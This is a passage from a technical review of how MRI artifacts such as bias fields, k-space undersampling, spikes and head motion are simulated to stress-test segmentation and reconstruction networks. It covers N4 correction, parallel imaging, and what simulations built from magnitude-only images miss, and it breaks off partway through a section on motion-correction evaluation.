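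Other generators have less basis in physics. *Automatic brain tissue segmentation in fetal MRI using convolutional neural networks* (2019) multiplied each slice by (X + x₀)² + (Y + y₀)², where X and Y are pixel coordinates, and rotated the pattern at random. The ranges for the offsets x₀ and y₀ came from a search over settings, which is reasonable for training but provides little evidence of which fields occur in practice. The function on ANTsPy's *ants.deeplearn.simulate bias field* page fits a smooth surface through ten random points. The page's example then rescales the log field to run from 0 to 1 and raises the exponential to the fourth power. This makes the example unsuitable for a stress test, because the brightest factor is e⁴, or about 55, times the darkest.

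Researchers can also calculate a field from the coil's design. *Multiparametric imaging with heterogeneous radiofrequency fields* did this for the transmit field of an idealized coil around the body. The field's standard deviation was 7% of its mean at 1.5 tesla, and strong dips appeared at 3 tesla. Such calculations give believable shapes, but they need a model of the coil and the body, and one pattern does not represent the variety of patients and scanners.

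### Fields that do the most damage

Testing with random fields measures a model's average performance. *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation* (2020) instead searches for the field that changes a particular model's output the most. The program places a grid of control points over the image, and their values determine a smooth field. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts those values to maximize the difference between the network's segmentations of the original image and of the image multiplied by the field. The search doesn't need an expert's outline, because both segmentations come from the model.

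The search was originally meant for training, but it can also serve as a stress test. Its result depends on how much the field is allowed to vary. With enough control points, the field could follow the border of an organ, which no real bias field would do. The follow-up, *Enhancing MR Image Segmentation with Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2021), therefore sets an explicit limit on the strength of the field. It also defines the control points on a log scale, so a grid of zeros leaves the image unchanged.

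A low Dice score under such a field shows that a harmful field exists within the limit, but it doesn't show that the field is likely to occur in patients' scans. Comparing two models also requires a separate search for each, since the worst field for one may hardly affect the other.

### How strong real fields are

The most useful yardstick for receiver unevenness in ordinary brain scans is the 10–30% variation that trained readers can work with, according to Despotović and colleagues. Taken as the difference between the darkest and brightest regions, that variation corresponds to a linear coefficient of 0.05 to 0.13. The example with a coefficient of 0.5 and typical draws from either version of TorchIO are far outside this range. MONAI's typical ratio of 1.1 is at the bottom of it. Raw images from surface coils can be much more uneven, as the calculation for a single loop suggests.

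Most published measurements concern transmission and usually report the flip angle, which is how far the pulse tips the nuclei. *Improvement in B1 + Homogeneity and Average Flip Angle* cites measurements in human hearts at 3 tesla in which the angle varied across the left ventricle by 31% to 66% of the intended value. *A local multi‐transmit coil combined with a high‐density receive array* found that, at 7 tesla with a standard head coil setting, the median angle in the cerebellum was 71% of the intended angle, and a quarter of the region received less than 53%. *Improved 7 Tesla transmit field homogeneity with reduced electromagnetic power deposition* simulated two settings of a newer coil and calculated that the strongest field in the head was 3.2 times the weakest in one setting and 4.8 times in the other.

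A 2.7-fold difference is therefore plausible for a transmit field at 7 tesla, but is better treated as an extreme for a routine brain scan at 1.5 or 3 tesla. Reporting the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor inside the head would let readers compare tests across tools, which they cannot do from a list of coefficients.

### Why normalization cannot remove the field

Most pipelines rescale the brightness of each scan before passing it to a model. Pérez-García and colleagues note that medical imaging software often rescales each image separately, since the same brightness value can represent different things on different scanners. A common method subtracts the image's mean brightness and divides by its standard deviation.

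In the earlier example, the bias factor falls from 1.1 at the front of the head to 0.8 at the back. White matter has an intensity of 110 at the front and 80 at the back, and gray matter has intensities of 88 and 64. If the four groups are equally large, the mean is 85.5 and the standard deviation is 16.6. After normalization, the values are 1.5 and −0.3 for white matter and 0.2 and −1.3 for gray matter, so gray matter at the front is still brighter than white matter at the back.

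Other rescalings of this kind, such as those using percentiles, a contrast curve or a standard histogram, would not help either, because they give equally bright voxels the same new value wherever they are. Removing the field requires a different factor at each position.

### How N4 estimates the field

The standard tool for correcting a bias field is N4, which Tustison, Avants and colleagues (2010) introduced in *N4ITK* as an improvement on an older algorithm called N3. N4 estimates the field from the image alone. It relies on a histogram of log brightness, which should have a few narrow peaks because a few tissues make up most of the head. A bias field widens these peaks by shifting the brightness of the same tissue by different amounts in different places.

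According to the documentation of ITK, an open-source library for image analysis, N4 alternates between sharpening the histogram and smoothing the resulting estimate of the field. In each round, it

1. sharpens the histogram of the current image and uses it to estimate the true brightness of each voxel;
2. subtracts this estimate from the current log brightness;
3. fits a smooth surface, called a B-spline, to the differences;
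4. subtracts the surface from the log image and starts again.

The rounds continue until the surface is nearly flat, and the sum of all the surfaces is the log bias field.

Suppose one region is 5% too dark. White matter there reads 95, close to a peak at 100, so the first estimate might be 99. Gray matter reads 76, and its estimate might be 79. Both estimates imply a correction of about 4%, which the smooth surface can fit. A small lesion also differs from its surroundings, but it covers too few voxels to change the surface much. A large area of swelling around a tumor is harder to preserve because it is also a broad change in brightness, and N4 may remove part of it.

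The result depends on the settings. The team working with 0.35-tesla scans tried several grid sizes for the surface and several numbers of refinement levels before choosing a combination. According to Slicer's *N4ITK MRI Bias correction* page, a meaningful mask, which tells the program which voxels to use, often improves the result. Software often saves time by estimating the field on a reduced copy of the scan and then dividing the full-size image by that field, as *Multi-Architecture Deep Learning for Early Alzheimer’s Detection in MRI* describes.

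### Adding the field before or after correction

Interpreting a test requires knowing where in this sequence the tester added the simulated field. If the tester adds it before N4, the model receives only what N4 fails to remove. Suppose N4 removes 90% of the log field in the linear example. The coefficient then drops from 0.5 to 0.05, and the difference between the edges drops from 2.7-fold to 1.1-fold. A small loss in Dice score would show that the whole pipeline is robust, but the model alone may not be. If the tester adds the field after N4, the model receives all of it, as it would in a hospital that skips the correction.

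Wang and colleagues added their simulated bias field before preprocessing, but the only preprocessing they describe is aligning the scans to a standard brain. The losses they report therefore seem to apply to a pipeline without N4, and they recommend bias field correction as the remedy.

The scan's own bias field causes another problem, because the simulated field multiplies it. The two may reinforce each other in one patient and partly cancel in the next. Fisch, Winter and colleagues (2024) avoided this when they trained the networks in *deepmriprep*, a tool that prepares brain scans for analysis. They ran N4 first and added artificial fields to the corrected images. A stress test can do the same, then score the model on the altered scans before and after a second round of N4. The difference between the scores shows how much the model depends on correction.

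*VHU-Net* (2025) presents a neural network for correcting bias fields in body scans. In its experiments, training a segmentation model on simulated bias fields improved the model's results, but correcting the images before segmentation improved them more.

### What multiplication cannot reproduce

Uneven reception brightens or darkens all tissue at a given point by the same factor, while uneven excitation can also change the contrast between tissues. When Leiden University Medical Center installed a 7-tesla scanner in 2007, its neuroradiologists saw flat contrast in part of the cerebellum and missing signal in the temporal lobes. Webb and colleagues recall that the neuroradiologists were not used to contrast varying across a single image, and that it made them less confident in their diagnoses.

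The reason is that tissues recover from a radio pulse at different speeds. For a common type of fast scan (a spoiled gradient echo), the signal is

signal = ρ · sin α · (1 − E) / (1 − E · cos α), with E = exp(−TR/T1)

where ρ is the density of hydrogen nuclei, α the flip angle, TR the time between pulses and T1 the tissue's recovery time. At 7 tesla, T1 is roughly 1.2 seconds in white matter and 2 seconds in gray. Suppose that ρ is equal in both, TR is 20 milliseconds and the scanner is set to 20°. Where the tissue receives the full 20°, white matter is 53% brighter than gray. Where it receives only 10°, white matter is 32% brighter.

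Both tissues also become brighter at 10°, white matter by a factor of 1.22 and gray matter by 1.42. A multiplicative field has only one factor at each position, so it cannot reproduce both changes. For the same reason, N4 can even out the overall brightness but cannot correct the low contrast.

Simulating uneven excitation properly requires maps of ρ and T1, which an ordinary MRI image does not contain. If a dataset has outlines of the main tissues, a tester could assign typical values to each and apply the formula with a realistic map of flip angles. This would lose the variation within each tissue and would not work for tumors, whose T1 varies widely. For a 1.5-tesla brain scan, a multiplicative field is probably close enough. At 7 tesla, a model could pass every test with multiplicative fields and still fail where the contrast between gray and white matter fades.

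## Simulating missing measurements and other k-space faults

Undersampling, like a bias field, is a multiplication, but it takes place in k-space and the factors are only ones and zeros. The program Fourier transforms the image I, multiplies the result by a mask M that is one for the samples the scanner measures and zero for those it skips, and transforms back:

zero-filled image = F⁻¹(M · F(I))

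Zero-filling puts zeros in place of the missing samples. The acceleration factor R is the number of samples in the full k-space divided by the number the scanner measures. In *Deep learning-based reconstruction for three-dimensional volumetric brain MRI* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a factor of 2 shortened a brain scan from over nine minutes to about four, and a factor of 4 shortened it to about two.

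### Skipping every second sample

Take an image that is a single line of eight pixels. Its k-space also has eight samples, numbered 0 to 7, and the mask keeps the even ones. This mask equals (1 + (−1)^k)/2. As with a phase error on every second line, the constant part reproduces the image and the alternating part adds a copy displaced by half the field of view, which is four pixels here:

new(x) = ½ · I(x) + ½ · I(x − 4)

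Pixels that leave the line at one end come back in at the other.

| Pixel | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True image | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy shifted by four | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Zero-filled image | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The object is five pixels wide, so it overlaps its own copy at pixels 1 and 5. Their true values are 4 and 2, but both are now 3. The zero-filled image contains only four different measurements, which are not enough on their own to recover eight brightness values. Keeping the odd samples instead would subtract the copy, and the magnitude image would show 1 at both pixels.

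Keeping only every Rth line of k-space produces R equally strong copies of the image, spaced 1/R of the field of view apart. TorchIO's ghosting transform removes every Rth line and keeps the rest, so its ghosts are weaker than the image.

### Random masks and the center of k-space

Suppose that the mask keeps each line at random with probability 1/R. The image still has an average weight of 1/R, but the interference no longer forms distinct copies. Each bright pixel instead leaks a little signal to every other position along the phase-encoding direction. Relative to what remains of the pixel itself, the typical strength of the leak is

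√((R − 1)/N)

where N is the number of lines. For R = 4 and N = 256, this is 0.11, whereas a regular mask would produce three copies with a relative strength of 1. The total energy of the interference is the same in both cases, and the random mask only spreads it out. Leaks from thousands of pixels add up with different signs and look much like noise. In a three-dimensional scan, the mask can vary along both slow directions, so N is the number of points in a whole plane and each leak is far weaker. Many such scans use a Poisson-disc mask, which picks points at random but enforces a minimum distance between them to avoid large gaps.

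Nearly all masks keep a block at the center of k-space because most of the signal's energy is there. A random mask that missed the central sample would lose the image's average brightness. Reconstruction software also uses the central block to estimate each receiver coil's sensitivity at each point in the image.

The size of the fully sampled central block matters when comparing tests. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Auditing Residual Drifting for Pathology-Preserving Accelerated Knee MRI*, kept the central 8% of k-space at fourfold acceleration and 4% at eightfold and twelvefold. In a scan with 320 lines, the fourfold mask would keep 80 lines, 26 of them in the center, which leaves about one line in five elsewhere. The twelvefold mask would keep 27 lines, 13 of them in the center, which leaves about one line in 22 elsewhere. Because the center is complete, broad shapes do not alias,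 so the interference consists mainly of outlines and fine texture.

### Blur and ringing

A mask can also keep the central K lines and drop everything outside them. This spreads each pixel along the phase-encoding direction according to

spread(n) = sin(πKn/N) / (N · sin(πn/N))

where n is the distance in pixels. The central peak reaches zero at a distance of N/K, which is the blur. Beyond it, the function swings between negative and positive values, and next to a sharp border these swings add up to ripples, known as Gibbs ringing.

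The first ripple overshoots by about 9% of the difference in brightness across the border. Suppose a scan has 256 lines and 1 mm pixels, and the mask keeps 64 lines. At a border between white matter with a value of 100 and fluid with a value of 20, the white matter's value becomes about 107 at 4 mm from the border and 96 at 8 mm. Keeping more lines moves the ripples closer to the border but does not make the first one smaller. Scanner software often tapers the outer lines, which weakens the ripples but adds some blur.

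*A Decoupled Uncertainty Model for MRI Segmentation Quality Estimation* (Shaw, Sudre and colleagues, 2021) used this kind of truncation to imitate scans with 2 to 12 times lower resolution. TorchIO's RandomAnisotropy transform also lowers the resolution, by a factor of 1.5 to 5, but works on the finished image. It discards voxels along one axis and fills them in again by interpolation, so it does not produce Gibbs ringing.

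### Spikes

Spikes are single bad samples that can appear when the scanner drives its gradients very hard, according to Pérez-García and colleagues. A spike of strength A at position (px, py), counted from the center of k-space, adds one stripe pattern to the image:

stripes(x, y) = (A / NxNy) · exp[2πi(px·x/Nx + py·y/Ny)]

The spike's position determines the width and angle of the stripes.

By default, TorchIO's RandomSpike adds one spike that is 1 to 3 times as strong as the largest value in k-space. This value is normally the central sample, which equals the sum of all voxels. The inverse transform divides by the number of voxels, so the spike produces stripes with an amplitude of 1 to 3 times the mean brightness of the stored array, including the air. If the mean is 30, tissue with a value of 100 varies between 70 and 130 at the weakest setting and between 10 and 190 at the strongest.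 Cropping away the air raises the mean and strengthens the stripes. Shaw and colleagues allowed spikes up to 10 times the maximum, which would hide the anatomy in this example.

### How scanners fill the gaps

Clinical scanners do not normally show the zero-filled image. They use several coils, and a fuller model of what coil c records is

y_c = M · F(S_c · x) + noise

where x is the true image and S_c the coil's sensitivity at each point. The software has to work back from the recordings to x. As Desai and colleagues point out, a single coil with fewer measurements than unknowns does not determine a unique image, so every method needs information from somewhere else.

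Parallel imaging gets the missing information from the coils. In the eight-pixel line, pixels 1 and 5 have true values of 4 and 2. Coil A has a sensitivity of 1.0 at pixel 1 and 0.5 at pixel 5, and coil B has the reverse. After aliasing, coil A reads (1.0 · 4 + 0.5 · 2)/2 = 2.5 and coil B reads (0.5 · 4 + 1.0 · 2)/2 = 2. If the sensitivities are known, these readings give two equations for two unknowns, and solving them recovers 4 and 2 exactly. SENSE solves such equations for every group of overlapping pixels. GRAPPA works in k-space and estimates each missing sample from its measured neighbors in all coils.

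The main remaining error is noise. If the two coils were more alike, with sensitivities of 1.0 and 0.9 at one pixel and 0.9 and 1.0 at the other, the same measurement noise would cause errors almost five times as large. The noise is therefore uneven and usually worst deep in the body, where the coils have the most similar sensitivities. Errors in the sensitivity estimates also leave faint aliased outlines.

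Compressed sensing relies on an assumption about images, namely that a few building blocks such as wavelets (small localized wave patterns) can describe them well. It searches for the image that minimizes

‖M · F(S · x) − y‖² + λ · ‖W · x‖₁

The first term measures disagreement with the recorded data. The second adds up the sizes of the wavelet coefficients, and λ sets the balance between the two. The method works best with random masks because they produce noise-like interference, which is spread over many small coefficients that the second term suppresses. A small, faint lesion also has small coefficients, so it may disappear with the interference. λ must be high enough to remove the interference but low enough to avoid a smooth, patchy image.

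Neural networks learn to fill in missing measurements from pairs of undersampled and full scans. Many restore the measured samples after each step, which is called data consistency, so that only the unmeasured samples come from the network. In the example images from Lyu and colleagues, simple networks smoothed the knee, while diffusion models, which produce an image over many denoising steps, left errors that varied from place to place.

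Networks can also add structure. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, tested this by inserting a signal, either a short line or a pair of dots, into synthetic brain images and simulating scans with eight coils. A second network was trained to tell the two signals apart. At 16.4-fold acceleration, the reconstruction network turned one line into something resembling two dots. It also raised the structural similarity index (SSIM), a score of resemblance to the full scan on which 1 means identical, from 0.59 to 0.81. Yet for most signal lengths, the second network told lines from dots no better on the reconstruction network's images than on plain images made without it. The improved appearance seems to have helped the four human readers more. They were right 96% of the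 time on the network's images and 89% on the plain ones.

A realistic test masks the multi-coil data, reconstructs the image as a hospital would, and then runs the model. Without this reconstruction step, the tester measures the response to aliasing that the model would rarely encounter. The procedure needs raw data from each coil, which a finished image does not contain.

### Why the order of faults matters

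When a test combines several faults, the program should add them in the order they arise in a scan. The patient moves, the coils weight the signal, spikes and noise enter during the measurement, and skipped lines contain no data. Shaw and colleagues therefore add spikes, then noise, before truncating or masking k-space.

Noise added after the undersampling mask also fills k-space lines that the scanner skipped. At acceleration factor R, this makes the noise in the zero-filled image √R times as strong as it should be, which is twice as strong at fourfold acceleration and four times as strong at sixteenfold. A spike added after the mask could also land on a skipped line.

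Spikes and noise are both added to the data, so they can be applied in either order if their strengths are fixed. If the program sets the noise relative to the total signal, the order matters, because a strong spike added first counts as signal and raises the noise level.

### What acceleration does to lesion segmentation

The largest losses in recent studies are in segmenting lesions. *End-to-end prostate lesion segmentation and detection from undersampled diffusion-weighted MRI* (Rotkopf, Schlimbach and colleagues, 2026) used raw data from 269 prostate exams, 64 of which had lesions that a radiologist rated as highly suspicious. The undersampling masks kept regularly spaced lines and a complete central band. The most robust model, which reconstructs and segments in one network, had an average Dice score of 0.40 on full data, 0.22 at eightfold acceleration and 0.12 at sixteenfold. A model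 given SENSE images reconstructed with zeros in place of the missing samples scored 0.14 at eightfold.

They also used the volume of predicted lesion to separate patients with such lesions from those without. They measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random patient with a lesion gets a higher score than a random patient without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The combined network's AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.63 at eightfold acceleration and was close to 0.5 at twelvefold. A conventional model that segmented magnitude images did just as well, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.64, although its outlines were worse.

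The same group studied breast lesions in *Robustness of breast lesion segmentation under MRI undersampling* (Rotkopf, Schlimbach and colleagues, 2026). On 63 exams with cancer, a standard network that received zero-filled magnitude images scored 0.52 on full data, 0.45 at fourfold acceleration and only 0.07 at sixteenfold. It missed the lesions completely in 73% of patients at sixteenfold and in all patients at 32-fold. A network with an extra processing stage in k-space scored almost the same as the standard network on full data, but 0.23 at sixteenfold.

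In both studies, the models had already seen undersampled scans during training. A model trained only on clean scans would probably lose more.

### Why knees hold up so much better

Morshuis, Hein and Baumgartner (2025), in *Understanding Benefits and Pitfalls of Current Methods*, found far smaller losses in two collections of knee scans. One has 299 usable scans with outlines of bone and cartilage, and the other has 155 with outlines of cartilage and the meniscus (the pad of tissue between the bones). The table shows their results for networks that segment zero-filled images, alongside the results for lesions.

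| Structure | Full data | 4× | 8× | 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate lesions, combined network | 0.40 | – | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Breast lesions, standard network | 0.52 | 0.45 | – | 0.07 |
| Knee bone and cartilage | 0.94 | – | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Knee cartilage and meniscus | 0.85 | – | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Even at 128-fold acceleration, the score for bone and cartilage was 0.90. This is partly because bones are large, have clear borders and look similar from one person to the next, so the center of k-space and the shapes learned in training provide much of the information needed to outline them. The knee scans were also three-dimensional, with random masks that varied along two directions.

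The other reason is that Morshuis and colleagues trained a new segmentation network for each acceleration factor and reconstruction method. Their scores show how much information about the knee remains after undersampling. In a stress test, the model stays fixed, and the drop in Dice score could be much larger. Both kinds of result are reported as a Dice score against an acceleration factor, so they are easy to confuse.

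Lyu and colleagues came closer to a stress test. They trained a classifier only on fully sampled knee scans, froze it, and gave it reconstructions of undersampled scans. They then counted flips, which are scans where the classifier's yes-or-no answer differed from its answer on the fully sampled scan. The table gives results at eightfold acceleration for five of the eight reconstructions they compared.

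| Reconstruction | SSIM | Meniscus flips | Cartilage flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-filled | 0.61 | 8% | 15% |
| U-Net (simple network) | 0.79 | 12% | 10% |
| SENSE-VarNet (with data consistency) | 0.81 | 11% | 11% |
| MoDL (with data consistency) | 0.81 | 12% | 10% |
| Lyu and colleagues' own method | 0.81 | 7% | 9% |

For the meniscus, zero-filled images changed the classifier's prediction less often than most of the learned reconstructions did, but for cartilage they changed it more often. The differences are small. The published rates are all close to multiples of 1/98, which suggests a test set of 98 scans, so 8% and 12% would be 8 and 12 knees. A changed prediction is also not necessarily an error, because the classifier may have been wrong about the full scan.

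### Image quality is a poor guide

Image-quality scores are a rough measure of severity. In the bone and cartilage scans, SSIM for zero-filled images fell from 0.86 at eightfold acceleration to 0.73 at 128-fold, and the Dice score fell with it. If image-quality scores predicted a model's errors, testers could measure the images without running the model.

At a fixed acceleration factor, the relationship between image quality and Dice score largely disappears. Morshuis and colleagues compared each scan's Dice score with its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures the average error per pixel. Within each method, the rank correlation was between 0 and −0.20 and never statistically significant. At 128-fold acceleration, compressed sensing had a slightly lower SSIM than the zero-filled image (0.72 against 0.73) but a slightly higher Dice score (0.91 against 0.90). One method that trains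 its reconstruction stage only to help segmentation had an SSIM of 0.48 at eightfold acceleration but a Dice score of 0.94.

Simpler measures do little better when the type of artifact varies. Shaw and colleagues applied five kinds of simulated artifact to brain scans and found that the Dice score for gray matter had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the signal-to-noise ratio and 0.20 with the contrast-to-noise ratio between gray and white matter. The segmentation network's uncertainty estimate correlated much more strongly with the Dice score, at −0.85. A score for the whole image gives errors that do not affect the structure of interest the same weight as errors that do.

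There is less evidence for radiologists. The review *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026) covers 84 studies that report image-quality scores. None of the studies it includes reports a rank correlation between a pixel-by-pixel score and radiologists' diagnostic assessments of learned reconstructions.

### Scans that were really faster

Nearly all of these results use full scans from which samples were later removed. *Parallel qMRI Reconstruction from 4x Accelerated Acquisitions* (2025) compares this with real acceleration. A network trained on simulated fourfold data scored 1.8 decibels lower in PSNR and 0.021 lower in SSIM on real fourfold scans than on simulated ones. The test used 140 slices from one person, and the reference image came from a separate twofold scan, so slight differences between the two scans may account for some of the drop.

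Moderate acceleration seems to work in practice. Lee, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of Compressed Sensing Accelerated Magnetization Prepared Rapid Acquisition Gradient Echo*, found that brain volumes measured on compressed-sensing scans were comparable to those from standard scans. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* describes a comparison of a two-minute brain protocol with a ten-minute one in 66 paired exams. Two neuroradiologists agreed on the main diagnosis in 65 of them. They preferred the slow protocol for noise and geometric distortion, but the fast one had milder motion artifacts. Simulated undersampling cannot show this benefit, because any movement during the original full-length scan already affects the data.

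## What is lost when the simulation starts from a finished image

Simulations of motion and undersampling begin with the Fourier transform of a clean image. Most public datasets provide magnitude images, because hospitals rarely keep the raw k-space. *Phase-map synthesis from magnitude-only MR images using conditional score-based diffusion models* (Sahin, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to storage limits and patient privacy. The transform of a magnitude image is a valid k-space, but it differs from the one the scanner measured.

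### Signal without phase

In a real scan, the signal's phase varies across the image, which affects how overlapping signals combine. A magnitude image has the same phase everywhere. In the earlier ghosting example, a phase error of 60° on every second line made a voxel of value 100 appear as 95 when the ghost of a voxel of value 80 fell on it. This assumed that both voxels had the same phase. If their phases differ, the result can be anything from 47, where the two signals partly cancel, to 127, where they add. Real ghosts can therefore leave light and dark bands on tissue where a magnitude-based simulation leaves only a faint overlay.

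An image without phase also has a symmetric k-space. The sample at (−kx, −ky) has the same strength as the one at (kx, ky) and the opposite phase, so each line duplicates the information in the line on the other side of the center. This makes missing or corrupted lines much easier to replace. *Motion artifact reduction for magnetic resonance imaging with deep learning* (Cui, Song and colleagues, 2023) tests a correction method built on public magnitude images, with as few as 35% of the lines unaffected by motion. If those lines fall at random, about 58% of the mirror pairs have at least one clean line. A method that exploits the symmetry therefore has more usable data than it would in a real scan.

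Sahin and colleagues measured how missing phase affects the training of networks that reconstruct undersampled scans. They trained the same network on k-space with real phase, with a smooth random phase, and with phase maps that a diffusion model had generated from the magnitude images. They tested each version on real single-channel k-space from 40 knee and 196 brain exams. Training with the smooth phase worked about as well as the others at low acceleration but produced much worse images at high acceleration. The generated phase maps gave nearly the same results as real phase.

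### Coils that stay in place

When a head moves, the receiver coils do not move with it. If T_t moves the head to its position at time t and M_t selects the lines measured then, coil c records

y_c = Σ M_t · F(S_c · T_t(x))

whereas a magnitude-based simulation computes

y = Σ M_t · F(T_t(b · x))

where b is the bias field left in the finished image. In the simulation, the shading turns with the head. For the single loop of radius 5 cm described earlier, tissue that moves from 2 cm to 3 cm away loses 21% of its signal. In the combined image, a gain in one coil partly offsets a loss in another, but the lines within each coil's data still disagree.

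Combining the coils leaves another trace, a dip in the signal at the k-space line where movement begins, which Dabrowski, Falcone and colleagues (2023) reported in *SISMIK for brain MRI*. Multiplying an image by a coil's sensitivity map mixes each k-space line with its neighbors, and lines from different head positions partly cancel when mixed. A network with only 272 parameters learned to locate the dip. A composite k-space made from a magnitude image has no such dip, so a motion detector trained on such data could not learn to use it.

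A simulator can add artificial coils, but their realism matters. *One for Multiple* (2023) trained reconstruction networks on synthetic data and got the worst results with sensitivity maps calculated from idealized coils. Using maps from one real scan improved the results markedly, and further scans added much less. Image content may matter less than the measurement process. *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction* (2026) generates its training data by adding phase and simulated coils to natural images.

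### Movement and parallel imaging

In *Simulating rigid head motion artifacts on brain magnitude MRI data*, Olsson, Millward and colleagues (2024) used scans in which the scanner had measured every second line and filled in the rest with GRAPPA. They point out that coil sensitivities depend on head position, so movement can make GRAPPA's weights wrong. A simulation that starts from magnitude data alone cannot reproduce this error.

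The eight-pixel example shows the effect for SENSE. Pixels 1 and 5 have true values of 4 and 2, and the software assumes sensitivities there of 1.0 and 0.5 for coil A and 0.5 and 1.0 for coil B. Suppose the head's new position changes these to 0.9 and 0.6 for coil A and 0.6 and 0.9 for coil B. The coils now read 2.4 and 2.1, and the software calculates pixel values of 3.6 and 2.4. A fifth of each pixel's signal has leaked into the other, even with no other motion in the image. In a full image, this leak appears as a faint copy of the anatomy, shifted by half the field of view.

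Movement also corrupts the coil sensitivity maps if it occurs during the measurements used to estimate them. *JSMoCo* (2023) simulates this by estimating the maps from k-space data that already contain motion.

### Changes in the main field

The magnetic field inside the head depends on the head's angle, because tissue and air become magnetized to different degrees. If turning the head changes the local field by Δf, in hertz, the signal gains a phase of 360° · Δf · TE, where TE is the time between the radio pulse and the echo. A change of 5 Hz adds only about 5° at an echo time of 3 milliseconds, which is typical of the fast T1-weighted scans used to measure brain anatomy, but 108° at 60 milliseconds. Leaving this effect out of the simulation therefore matters most for T2*-weighted scans, which use long echo times to make small field differences visible, for example around blood.

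Movement also affects what Safari and colleagues call spin history. Tissue that moves into a slice may have received its last radio pulse at a different time from the tissue around it, so its signal is weaker or stronger. Rearranging k-space lines cannot reproduce this change.

### The order of slices and lines

In a two-dimensional scan, the scanner usually collects one line or group of lines of k-space from every slice before it returns to the first slice for the next. A sudden movement therefore affects nearly the same part of k-space in every slice. It can also bring in tissue that the clean scan never measured. *Data Consistent Deep Rigid MRI Motion Correction* (Singh, Dey and colleagues, 2023) used brain scans with slices 5 mm thick and 1 mm gaps between them. If the head nods, tissue from a gap enters the slice, and a simulator can only estimate its brightness by interpolation.

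The order in which the scanner collects lines within a slice matters just as much. In those scans, the scanner collected each slice in six groups of lines, called shots, ten seconds apart. The second shot contained the center of k-space, while the last two had about a thousandth of its signal energy, so movement just before the fifth shot would leave almost no trace. Movement between the second and third shots was the hardest to correct and accounted for nine of the fifteen cases that Singh and colleagues' method rejected as failures. TorchIO's motion function instead simulates a scanner that fills k-space steadily from one edge to the other.

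### Missing faces and skulls

Public brain scans often have the face removed to protect the volunteer's identity. If the volunteer moved during the scan, ghosts of the eyes or jaw may still lie across the brain, because the artifact formed before the face was removed. A simulation that starts from the defaced scan cannot produce these ghosts. It also spreads artifacts into the empty region where the face was, so Olsson and colleagues had to blank out this region again after the simulation. They mainly used quality measures that barely depend on the background, because defacing makes measures of stray signal in the air less reliable.

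Skull stripping removes even more, including scalp fat, which is very bright on many scans and would cause strong ghosts. It also leaves an abrupt border between the brain and the zero-valued background, where the simulation probably produces ringing that a real scan would not have.

### Two fuller simulators

Singh and colleagues simulate movement with raw data from 44 coils. Their program

1. reconstructs a still image and estimates each coil's sensitivity map;
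2. picks one of the six shots at random and, from then on, displaces the head within the slice by up to 10 mm along each axis and 10° of rotation;
3. multiplies the image by each coil's map, Fourier transforms it and keeps the lines that belong to each shot;
4. adds complex noise averaging 5% of each coil's signal energy.

The corrupted data, with two of every three lines missing, then go through an ordinary parallel imaging reconstruction. But the still image in the first step is a magnitude image. The coil maps are complex, so they restore the phase differences between coils, though probably not the phase that all coils share. Singh and colleagues also list through-plane motion, movement during a shot and spin history among the effects they leave out.

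In a more realistic test, the same person was scanned in two head positions, and the early shots of one scan were joined to the late shots of the other. The combined k-space data reflect the real coil sensitivities, phase and magnetic field in both positions, and omit only the movement between them. However, each example requires two scans.

*Physics-Aware Motion Simulation for T2\*-Weighted Brain MRI* (Eichhorn, Hammernik and colleagues, 2023) focuses on changes in the magnetic field during head motion. It starts with 116 complex T2\*-weighted datasets from 59 healthy volunteers, so the phase is available. For each point in time, the simulation moves the head in three dimensions. If the average displacement exceeds 0.5 mm, it also multiplies the image by exp(−2πi · Δf · TE), where Δf is a random, smoothly varying field change of up to 5 Hz. It then selects the k-space lines in the order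 the scanner measured them.

When the simulation included the field changes, it showed stronger blurring and wave-like patterns at later echoes, as did a scan of a person who really moved. This comparison was visual and used one example. The simulated field changes were random, whereas real ones depend on the head's position. Measuring the real ones would require scanning each person in several positions.

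| | TorchIO | Singh and colleagues | Eichhorn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase | None | Differences between coils | Yes |
| Separate coils | No | Yes | No |
| Parallel imaging | No | Yes | No |
| Field changes | No | No | Yes, random |
| Order of lines | Edge to edge | Six actual shots | Actual order |
| Movement | Random, 3D | Random, within the slice | Recorded, 3D |

### Recorded movement and random draws

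Eichhorn and colleagues took the movement in their simulation from functional MRI, which scans the whole brain every few seconds to follow its activity. Aligning these images shows how the head moved. They extracted 132 movement curves, each nearly four minutes long, from 62 such series. They then generated more training curves by finding the main patterns of variation among the original training curves and combining those patterns with random weights.

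Unlike independent random draws, recorded motion curves preserve the order of head positions. If a head drifts steadily by 1 mm during a scan with 180 lines and 1 mm voxels, the shift theorem implies that the finest details move by about one voxel and coarser ones by less, which blurs the image slightly. The same positions in random order would produce a noise-like haze, as the line-by-line displacements in FRNET do.

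Recorded motion curves are less reliable for small displacements, because errors in aligning the functional images can look like movement. Partly for this reason, Eichhorn and colleagues simulated only displacements above a threshold. They did not compare recorded curves with random draws on people who really moved, so the gain in realism is plausible but unmeasured. According to the review by Spieker, Eichhorn and colleagues (2023), *Deep Learning for Retrospective Motion Correction in MRI*, many simulators still use only a few positions, and some restrict movement to the plane of the slice.

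### Simulations from raw data can still be too easy

Wang, Klug and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation of MRI Motion Correction*, collected raw data from eight volunteers, each scanned once while lying still and three times with prompted motion. They also simulated similar movements on fully sampled k-space from another dataset, using the same acceleration and a similar random order of shots. They matched eight severely corrupted real scans with eight simulated ones of similar severity and ran the same motion correction method on all sixteen.

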